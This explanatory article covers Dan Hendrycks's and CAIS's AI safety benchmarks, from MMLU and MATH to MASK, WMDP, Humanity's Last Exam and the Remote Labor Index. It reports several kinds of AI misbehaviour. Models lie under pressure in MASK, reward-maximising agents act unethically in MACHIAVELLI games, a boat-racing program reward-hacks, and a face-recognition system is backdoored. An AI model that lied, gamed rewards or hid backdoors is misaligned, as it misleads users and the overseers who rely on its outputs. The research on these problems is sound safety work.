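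Anyone can download the tests for free. The three image tests are especially easy to adopt because they reuse ImageNet's classes, so a lab can run them on a classifier it already has. But because the questions and answers are public, later models may be trained on them. Hendrycks and Dietterich could only ask researchers to state whether they had trained their models on the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

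The work needed more and more people. The softmax baseline and ImageNet-C each had two authors, MMLU had seven and ImageNet-R had 13. Steven Basart, then at the University of Chicago, and Hendrycks's supervisors, Song and Steinhardt, worked on all five later tests. Much of the work was manual. For ImageNet-A, graduate students memorised several hundred classes so they could spot photographs that fit more than one, and spent months choosing the images.

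## Why would building benchmarks make AI safer?

Machine learning researchers can't directly test the broad worry that future AI systems could escape human control. Hendrycks argues that benchmarks turn parts of this worry into problems they can measure. In his account, researchers then compete to raise the scores, as they do on other tests, and the field of AI safety grows without its members first having to agree about the risk of extinction. Hendrycks and his co-authors made this argument in 2021 and 2022. They also proposed a rule for deciding what counts as progress in safety, which his two best-known language tests, MMLU and MATH, fit badly.

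### From a worry to a research problem

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, listed problems that researchers could start on with the models of the time. ("ML" is machine learning.) Two of the four authors worked at Google and OpenAI, and the other two were Hendrycks and Steinhardt. They divided the problems into four areas:

- Robustness: withstanding attacks and unusual events. A self-driving car has to recognise stop signs, but it should disregard one that a traffic officer is holding upside down.
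- Monitoring: noticing hazards, including hidden ones. An attacker could train a building's face-recognition system to admit anyone who wears a certain piece of jewellery, and the system would behave normally with everyone else.
- Alignment: giving systems goals that match human values. In a boat-racing game, a program earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats instead of finishing the race.
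- Systemic safety: reducing dangers in a system's surroundings. Machine learning could help find and patch flaws in ordinary software before attackers use them to take control of an AI system.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known list from 2016, had focused on robustness and alignment. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that the 2021 list broadened the meaning of safety by adding monitoring and systemic effects.

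Hendrycks and colleagues gave two main reasons not to wait. First, according to a report for the US Department of Defense that they cite, about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. Second, they argued that competition tempts companies to cut corners, as with Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months, killing 346 people. A larger research community could make safety features cheaper, and regulators could set stricter standards if solutions already existed.

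None of these reasons depends on believing that AI could cause extinction, and this was deliberate. In *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks and a co-author explained that the paper was for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk (the risk of extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential). This approach can recruit people who would otherwise stay away, but someone who joins to work on stop signs has no particular reason to choose the problems that matter most for preventing extinction.

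Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, made the connection to extinction explicit. They borrowed a rough equation from the study of industrial accidents:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact. A chemical plant can use less dangerous chemicals (hazard), move away from towns (exposure) or give workers protective clothing (vulnerability). Similarly, alignment reduces the hazard from a model, monitoring reduces exposure, robustness reduces vulnerability, and systemic safety can reduce all three.

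The two researchers also explained why small, measured gains could matter against a catastrophe. Engineers count reliability in "nines". If a system works with probability *p*, its number of nines is:

*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*)

A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. Each extra nine cuts the chance of failure to a tenth. If an existential catastrophe had a constant 1% chance of happening each year, humanity could expect to last about 100 years, and at 0.1%, about 1,000. This argument works only if a benchmark measures the kind of reliability that would prevent the catastrophe, and researchers cannot test that directly before the dangerous systems exist.

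Benchmarks also affect which problems researchers choose. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommends choosing problems by their importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much progress extra work would bring). A problem is more likely to be tractable if it has a benchmark with rising scores. The paper's running example is anomaly detection, which Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax baseline addressed in 2016. After years of work on the problem, detectors might be simple and reliable enough for governments to require them in a crisis.

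### Improving safety relative to capabilities

A model can score higher on a safety benchmark just because it is better at everything. Such a model makes fewer careless mistakes, but it can also do more damage if a criminal uses it or people lose control of it. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore proposed that safety research should improve safety relative to general capabilities, the broad competence that raises scores on most tests, and that researchers should measure a new method's effect on both.

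Suppose, using invented numbers, that a classifier labels 75% of ordinary photographs correctly and detects unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 80%. One method raises the AUROC to 85% and leaves the accuracy at 75%. Another raises the AUROC to 87% and the accuracy to 83%. The second method has the higher safety score, but much of its gain may come from general improvements that other researchers would have made anyway. Only the first method clearly satisfies the rule. The two researchers call the extra accuracy in the second case a "capabilities externality", a side effect that safety work has on general capabilities.

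*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* shows that more accurate ImageNet classifiers tend to be better at detecting anomalies, but that detection can also improve without a substantial rise in accuracy.

The rule is hard to obey because many techniques improve safety and capabilities together. Training a model on a large general dataset before its main task makes it more accurate and more robust. A system that plans further ahead may avoid irreversible mistakes, but it can also achieve more difficult goals. Companies describe training language models on users' preferences as alignment, but users prefer smarter models, so this training can also improve capabilities. Truthfulness is partly accuracy, which is a capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advised safety researchers to concentrate on its other parts, honesty and calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right).

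Hendrycks and Mazeika also answered researchers who say they need more capable models to study long-term dangers. They replied that many neglected problems can already be studied and that others will build those models anyway. Some companies argue that they must stay ahead of less careful rivals because they have the best motives. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubted that such a lead would last, and thought the same resources might reduce more risk if they went to safety research.

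Under the strict form of the rule, safety researchers avoid raising capabilities at all. This could rule out useful work, since a model that understands its instructions better is less likely to cause an accident by misreading them. Holding back might also only delay the capability gains briefly, until someone else does the same work. The weaker form permits most of this useful work because it allows capabilities to improve as long as safety improves more, but nobody has a common unit for comparing the two.

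### Did MMLU and MATH speed up the race?

The main objection to Hendrycks's benchmarks is that, by his own argument, a benchmark that can direct a whole field towards safety can also direct it towards capabilities. MMLU and MATH measure knowledge and reasoning, and the companies racing to build stronger models adopted both as targets. MATH also came with training problems and practice exercises, which are useful for improving a model as well as measuring it.

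The history of record scores supports the objection more strongly for MATH than for MMLU. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, traced the sources of these gains. In 2022, Google's Minerva raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50.3% after extra training on 26 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical material. In 2023, OpenAI researchers reached 69.6% with a version of GPT-4 that also had extra mathematical training. By contrast, GPT-4 had no special training for MMLU and set the record mainly because it was larger and had learned from more data.

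Google and OpenAI also had commercial reasons to improve mathematical reasoning, and they could have used other collections of problems. No one can observe how fast models would have improved without MATH, so the size of its effect is unknown.

One reply is that so many people already work on capabilities that another benchmark makes little difference. Hendrycks and Mazeika described capabilities research as "obviously not neglected". But anyone who makes this argument has to explain why benchmarks would help safety a lot while barely speeding up capabilities. The best explanation is that safety has far fewer researchers, so a new benchmark has a larger effect there. That is a reason to build safety benchmarks, but not to build MMLU.

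Another reply is that governments and researchers need to know how fast AI is improving. A fixed test lets them record a forecast and later check it against the result. It can also show that experts' intuitions are wrong.

### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

Steinhardt's research group started such a contest in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Participants predicted the best score on four benchmarks for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. They gave full probability distributions as well as single figures. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported the first results:

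| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10 with adversarial images | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

On MATH, forecasters expected a gain of about six percentage points in the first year, but the actual gain was 43. The MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far tails of the forecast distributions. Robustness to adversarial images, the only safety measure in the contest, was also the only benchmark that improved more slowly than expected. That fits the worry that capabilities are outpacing safety, but one benchmark in one year is weak evidence.

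The MATH forecast looked worse because Google happened to publish its result on the day the forecasts came due. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty participants could express. Neither problem fully explains the error. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, using software without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the MATH record would be above 50.3% even in 2026. Steinhardt had been surprised in 2021 that the contest's forecast for 2025 was above 50%, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

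Forecasts improved in the second year, at least among people who followed AI closely. In July 2022, Steinhardt published probability distributions for the June 2023 results. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, so neither was a surprise. Forecasts on the site Metaculus were about as accurate. Hypermind's participants predicted the MATH result well, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range. In a separate tournament, "superforecasters", people with strong track records in general forecasting, at first gave a 5% chance that the top MATH score would be above 55% in 2024, but it had already reached 69.6% by June 2023.

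Later forecasts on harder tests have varied in accuracy. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median participant predicted that by the end of 2025 AI would score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks. The actual scores were 40.7% and 72.6%. The forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reported that a January prediction about the length of software tasks models could complete looked too cautious by early March.

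The contest shows that MATH and MMLU gave an early, public warning that experts were underestimating progress. Whether the warning made anyone safer depends on how people responded to it. One reader commented that Steinhardt's first report had probably made them more worried about AI than anything else posted on the forum LessWrong that year, but a company could have read the same figures as encouragement to invest.

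### Putting safety benchmarks to the test

Hendrycks's rule also raises the question of whether tests built specifically for safety measure anything besides general capabilities. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined this for dozens of benchmarks. The title refers to presenting progress in general capabilities as progress in safety. Both lead authors worked at CAIS, and Hendrycks contributed the idea for the paper.

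The researchers first gave each model a single capabilities score. They ran 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled each test's results to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the results that varied most between models, and took that sum as the capabilities score. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the models' results, and ranged from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B to −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. MMLU and MATH were two of the 12 tests, so they count as measures of capabilities in CAIS's own study.

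Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capabilities score and by their result on each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, the correlation (when there are no ties) is:

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

It is 100% when the rankings match, 0% when they have no relation and −100% when one is the reverse of the other. The following example uses invented numbers, with ranks in brackets.

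| Model | Knowledge test | Maths test | Capabilities score | Safety test 1 | Safety test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 50 | 2.0 (1) | 80 (1) | 55 (3) |
| B | 60 | 20 | 0.0 (3) | 70 (2) | 40 (5) |
| C | 50 | 40 | 0.5 (2) | 66 (3) | 70 (1) |
| D | 40 | 30 | −0.5 (4) | 50 (4) | 62 (2) |
| E | 30 | 10 | −2.0 (5) | 35 (5) | 50 (4) |

Model A is 20 points above the mean on both capabilities tests. Each test has a standard deviation of 14.14, so A's rescaled result is 1.41 on both. With only two positively correlated tests, the method weights them equally, at 0.71 each, so A's capabilities score is 0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 1.41, or 2.0. On safety test 1, only B and C change places, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. On safety test 2, the squared differences add up to 14 and the correlation is 30%.

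Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The results below are for chat models, except those for ImageNet-A, which uses image classifiers and compares them by their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. A higher score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
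|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | classifying photographs that fooled ResNet-50 | 97.9% |
| QuALITY | answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | predicting everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | treating different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
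| CrowS-Pairs | avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capabilities, including two of Hendrycks's own, ETHICS and ImageNet-A. ETHICS scores had an 81.6% correlation with the amount of computation used in training, so a company could expect a better score just from building a larger model. ImageNet-A may have measured something distinct when it appeared, but by 2024 it ranked classifiers almost exactly as ordinary ImageNet did. These results make it harder to accuse the researchers of designing the study to flatter Hendrycks's work, although MACHIAVELLI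 and WMDP, which he also helped to build, did well.

A high correlation shows that more capable models tend to score better on a benchmark, but the property the benchmark measures can still be important. Moral knowledge, for example, may well matter for safety, but if it improves with every larger model, specialist safety researchers could spend their time better elsewhere. The correlation also doesn't show that a particular method improved only capabilities. A researcher can still use ETHICS to compare two training methods on the same model, where general competence stays roughly constant.

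A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is good, since a benchmark that gave random scores would also have a correlation near zero. The 40% line is also imprecise. With 26 models, chance can easily move a weak correlation by 20 points, and eight of the models came from the Qwen-1.5 family. The correlation also depends on the scoring method. TruthfulQA had a correlation of 81.2% when models chose from a list of answers, but only 32.8% when they wrote their own and the researchers scored only whether those answers were true.

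WMDP's strong negative result has a different meaning because the benchmark's safety score rises when a model answers fewer of its knowledge questions correctly. More capable models therefore naturally score worse. Although the benchmark is closely related to capabilities, a company can't improve its score just by building a stronger model, so Ren and colleagues consider it a poor tool for safetywashing.

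The choice of formula can decide whether a test rewards safety or capabilities, as measures of calibration show. For a single yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an answer is right, the Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better. If *c* is the model's confidence and *a* is the share of answers it gets right at that confidence, the score splits into two parts:

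Brier score = average of (*a* − *c*)² + average of *a*(1 − *a*)

The first part is calibration error. The second shrinks as a model becomes very accurate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one model is always 70% confident and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.21. Another model is always 95% confident but is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident, yet its Brier score is 0.0925, less than half the first model's. Across chat models, the Brier score on MMLU had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. The square root of the first part alone had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy.

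Warnings about how to use a benchmark have not prevented misuse. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes ambiguous questions that invite stereotyped answers and a second set in which the text supplies the right answer. The second set is there for comparison and mostly tests reading ability, and its correlation with capabilities is 76.8%. But Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result, as Ren and colleagues point out. Similarly, Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied the relative mCE with ImageNet-C in 2019 to separate robustness from accuracy, but later researchers drifted towards measures that reward accuracy. Ren and colleagues therefore want designers to build the separation into the main score and to publish each new safety benchmark's correlation with capabilities.

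## Which benchmarks has the Center built, and what did they find?

Since 2023, CAIS has released benchmarks that test how models behave when misbehaviour is rewarded, what they know that could help someone build a weapon, and how close they come to human experts and workers. The first two kinds are meant to measure safety separately from general capabilities, as Hendrycks's rule requires. The third measures capabilities directly, so the objection to MMLU applies to it too. CAIS made most of these benchmarks with Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers.

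### MACHIAVELLI: points against ethics

ETHICS tests whether a model can predict moral judgements, while MACHIAVELLI, which the Center's *Work overview* dates to April 2023, measures the model's own choices. An AI agent plays text games that reward it for reaching goals, and researchers compare those rewards with how ethically it behaved. In a hypothetical game where a character can win a throne by poisoning a rival or lose it by playing fair, an agent that only maximizes points would poison the rival.

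In the safetywashing study, more capable models tended to behave worse on MACHIAVELLI. But the benchmark's games are openly fictional, so a model that poisons a rival in one may only be role-playing.

### MASK: lying and being mistaken

A model that gives a false answer may be lying or mistaken. Tests of factual accuracy can't separate the two, and they make a model look more honest as it learns more. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares what a model asserts with what it appears to believe. It defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intention that someone else accept the statement as true. Accuracy is measured separately, by whether the belief matches the facts.

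MASK has 1,500 examples written by people, of which 1,000 are public. Each one concerns a checkable proposition, for instance that the US poverty rate in 2020 was, or was not, above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) The test then has three steps:

1. The model receives a task that gives it a reason to state something false. It might have to write a press statement for a client who wants to deny that poverty was above 5%.
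2. The researchers ask the same model about the proposition in neutral terms. They ask three times directly and, for yes-or-no propositions like this one, twice more indirectly. If the model doesn't know or contradicts itself, they record that it has no belief.
3. A second language model works out which answer each response commits to, and a program compares the answer given under pressure with the belief.

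A model that believes the rate was above 5% but denies it in the press statement has lied. If it believes the rate was 4% and writes that, it is honest but wrong. A vague reply such as "some people say" counts as evasion.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model that always evaded would score 100%. The researchers therefore also reported how often each model openly told the truth, which none did in more than 46% of cases.

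Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (a correlation of −59.9%). One possible reason for the lower honesty is that these models are better at following instructions, including instructions that call for a false statement.

That possibility also affects whether "lying" is the right word. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which used MASK to test a way of making models more honest, the benchmark applies six kinds of pressure. One requires the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and another requires it to produce disinformation on request. A critic could call this obedience. Ren and colleagues wrote scenarios in which the output could plausibly mislead real people, but they assumed the intent to mislead without checking for it in each case.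 Models did tend to admit afterwards that they had lied, which supports the researchers' interpretation. Even if the critic is right, the result matters to anyone who relies on what a model writes.

Small differences between models' scores mean little, because researchers who labelled 150 examples by hand agreed with the automated verdict 86.4% of the time. The published scores are also for models from early 2025, so they are a poor guide to 2026 models.

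In April 2026, CAIS researchers reported on a more contested subject, the "functional wellbeing" of AI models, by which they mean a consistent tendency to treat some experiences as good and others as bad. They measured it in several independent ways, and the measures agreed more closely in larger models. Larger models also tried to end bad experiences when they could. As with belief in MASK, the evidence is consistent behaviour, and the researchers do not claim that current models are conscious.

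### WMDP: dangerous knowledge and its removal

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. A public test of weapons knowledge could teach people how to build weapons. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid this by using questions about prerequisites for the dangerous knowledge, neighboring topics, or single components of it. The paper lists 4,157 questions, while the Center's *AISN #45* (2024), a newsletter reviewing the year, gives 3,668.

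The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop. CAIS and Scale AI worked with academics and with specialists from organisations such as SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Two more experts checked the biology and chemistry questions for sensitive information, and lawyers checked the whole set against US export controls.

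A low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that fails these questions probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model that passes may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. To check whether the public questions are a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge, the researchers tested two models on 122 biosecurity questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Each model scored about the same on these as on the public questions. This is encouraging, but the check covered only two models and one of the three fields.

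WMDP also serves as a test of unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. Companies mostly train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge stays in the model, and a user who gets past the refusal can reach it. Li and colleagues proposed an unlearning method called CUT. It works on the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads a text. Let *M*₀(*x*) be those numbers at one layer of the original model for a text *x*, and *M*(*x*) the same numbers in the copy being changed. CUT first looks for a direction that leads from expertise to ignorance:

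*h* = *M*₀("You are a novice at [topic]") − *M*₀("You are an expert at [topic]")

It then adjusts the copy to make the following total as small as possible:

Loss = average of ‖*M*(*x*) − [*M*₀(*x*) + *c* × *h*]‖² over dangerous texts + *α* × average of ‖*M*(*x*) − *M*₀(*x*)‖² over harmless texts

The double bars stand for distance, and *c* and *α* set the strength of each part. The first average pushes the copy towards a novice's state when it reads about the dangerous topic, and the second keeps it close to the original on everything else. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, *h* were (−2, 1) and *c* were 1. If the original model computed (3, 1) on a dangerous text, the target would be (1, 2). If it computed (0, 4) on a harmless text, the target would stay at (0, 4).

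CUT brought two openly available models close to the 25% expected from guessing:

| Model | WMDP biosecurity (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

Although overall MMLU scores fell only slightly and college biology scores stayed about the same, scores on virology and computer security fell sharply, so the method also removed knowledge that doctors and cybersecurity defenders need. MMLU's virology questions contain many errors, so the damage there is hard to measure. Li and colleagues suggested giving approved users, such as virologists, access to the unaltered model. They did not try to remove chemical knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the drawbacks.

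How well the removal lasts depends on who holds the model. Li and colleagues were considering a company that keeps the model on its own servers and shows users only its answers. A simple classifier they trained on the altered models' internal numbers answered the questions only slightly better than chance. An automated attack also failed to recover the answers, though they tried it on just two questions. The removal is harder to preserve in models that anyone can download, because users can restore dangerous knowledge through further training.

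In 2024, CAIS researchers developed safeguards meant to survive such training in downloadable models. The year-end newsletter still described robust removal as valuable if researchers could achieve it. Researchers still use WMDP to compare methods. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), two small models scored lower on WMDP and slightly higher on MMLU with a new method, UUE, than with RMU, the WMDP team's later method. But that comparison uses multiple-choice accuracy, which can fall while some of the knowledge stays in the model.

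HarmBench, also from 2024, tests how reliably models refuse harmful requests. The Center reports that the US and UK AI Safety Institutes used it to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam* to replace MMLU, which had become too easy for the best models. The newer test has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, from classical ballet to quantum mechanics. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest need a short exact answer.

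CAIS and Scale AI asked specialists for original questions and offered $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the best 50 and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question they accepted could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people from 50 countries contributed.

Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. If the question had an exact answer, every model had to get it wrong. If it was multiple-choice, at most one could get it right, to allow for a lucky guess. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions passed and went to reviewers with graduate degrees. The organisers and reviewers chose the final set from these.

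The first scores were very low: 2.7% for GPT-4o, 8.0% for o1 and 13.4% for o3-mini, which attempted only the questions without images. They were low in large part because of the filter. Phan and colleagues warned that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

Models were also badly overconfident, with a typical gap of 73 to 89 percentage points between their stated confidence and their accuracy. The filter exaggerates this as well. A perfectly calibrated model that is 70% confident on 100 questions would get 30 wrong. If a test keeps only those 30, the model appears to be 70% confident and never right. But the overconfidence was real, because DeepSeek-R1, which took no part in the filtering, still had a gap of 73 points.

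Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% on the exam by the end of 2025. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) reported in February that the best score on the exam's public leaderboard was about 38%. That score came several model generations after the first results, and newer models have appeared since.

### The dispute over the answer key

In July 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for scientists, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used an AI agent to search the scientific literature and had human experts review the findings. According to Ríos's (2025) summary in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, published research contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of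 questions it had vetted, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

Such errors could get through review because reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. The filter then increased the share of faulty questions, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong official answers, and models solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and practically all 50 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 21%, and expert review has to remove the faulty questions afterwards.

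Phan and colleagues responded with their own estimate, based on a check of 200 questions, that experts disagree with 15.4% of the official answers in the public set. Because the sample was small, the true figure could easily be five percentage points higher or lower. For biology, chemistry and health, they found about 18%. The figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, if they counted every question that a single reviewer disputed. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must disagree with an answer before it counts as wrong.

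Phan and colleagues also defended some of the contested questions. A few rest on contributors' own laboratory experience, which a literature search will not confirm. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, which need not be certain. These points are reasonable, but they fit poorly with the paper's promise of unambiguous, easily verified answers. Even a 15% rate of faulty questions is more than double the 6.49% that critics estimated for MMLU, and it makes very high scores hard to interpret. Phan and colleagues promised a second version, HLE-Rolling, which they would keep correcting and extending.

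### The Remote Labor Index: paid freelance work

High exam scores don't show that a model can do a job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, game design and data analysis. Freelancers had already done most of them for pay. Each project comes with the original instructions, any input files and the finished human work. On average, the projects took people 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less.

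An AI agent receives the instructions and files and must deliver the finished product. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects it completes to this standard. The researchers had first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

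In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed with 2.1% each, one project fewer. Nearly half of all deliverables were of poor quality, more than a third were incomplete and about a sixth included corrupted files. In one typical failure, an agent produced an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and simple interactive charts.

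Automation rate treats a logo and a building design alike. Manus's successful projects were worth $1,720 in total, or about 1.2% of the value of the whole set, so it did better on the cheaper work. For this reason Mazeika and colleagues also calculate "autoflation", the fall in the cost of the whole set if clients always choose the cheapest acceptable worker:

Autoflation = 1 − (sum of the lowest acceptable cost of each project) / (sum of the human costs)

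If three projects cost $100, $200 and $700, and an AI agent can do only the first, for $10, the total falls from $1,000 to $910, so autoflation is 9%.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is less impressive than it sounds because almost all the work failed. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI work becomes more complex. Close cases will then matter more, and the evaluators spent an average of only 11.4 minutes on each comparison.

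Scores rose quickly in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The previous best was 4.17%. In July, The Decoder and Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reported 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of about one project. CAIS also improved the software that lets the models use tools, so better models may not account for the whole sixfold rise since October.

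The benchmark leaves much of remote work untested, including projects that require talking to a client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect higher scores to go along with greater practical usefulness. But they say the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can take over whole digital professions.

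### "A Definition of AGI"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people's abilities in all areas, but researchers disagree on what would count. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers; Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI; and Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google.

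"A Definition of AGI" takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's results on many mental tests vary together. Most major intelligence tests are based on this theory. The paper groups the abilities into ten areas worth ten points each, and an AI must score all 100 points to count as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
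|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in two years, but both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and keep it after the conversation ends.

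*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the total because it hides this gap. Adding up the points treats strength in one ability as if it could make up for the absence of another. An AI that could never remember anything new would still get 90 points if it were perfect at everything else, although it would be useless for many jobs. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero, which seems too harsh for a model that had clearly improved. The objection has less force against the definition itself, since an AI with any missing ability falls short of 100. It applies to the percentages in between, which are the figures people quote.

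Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to weight the areas equally, which the psychological theory does not dictate. They did so to reward breadth, so speed at simple tasks counts as much as reasoning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with fixing its areas in advance, which stops a company from claiming AGI based on a few favourable tests. It also points out that the definition does not specify whether an AI qualifies if it performs well only when a person prompts it.

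Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI describes tasks but, unlike a typical benchmark, has no fixed set of questions. Testers use the best material available at the time, so the definition should age more slowly than MMLU did, but two careful testers could arrive at different totals for the same model. They also warn that the total does not directly predict automation. GPT-5 had 57% of the points for AGI and completed 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

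### SafeBench: paying others to build tests

CAIS has also paid outsiders to write benchmarks. Its SafeBench competition offered three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000, with support from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Entries had to measure robustness, monitoring, alignment or uses of AI for safety. These categories closely follow the list of problems that Hendrycks and his co-authors published in 2021. By the end of 2024, 120 researchers had registered.

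### What changed after Berkeley

CAIS still builds tests that leave models plenty of room for improvement. Humanity's Last Exam filters its questions much as ImageNet-A filtered its images, but with several models instead of one. WMDP has the same four-option format as MMLU and uses MMLU to check how much general knowledge a model keeps after unlearning. Most of the newer benchmarks still produce a headline score that is easy to compare, and outside researchers can download at least part of each benchmark that CAIS built with Scale AI.

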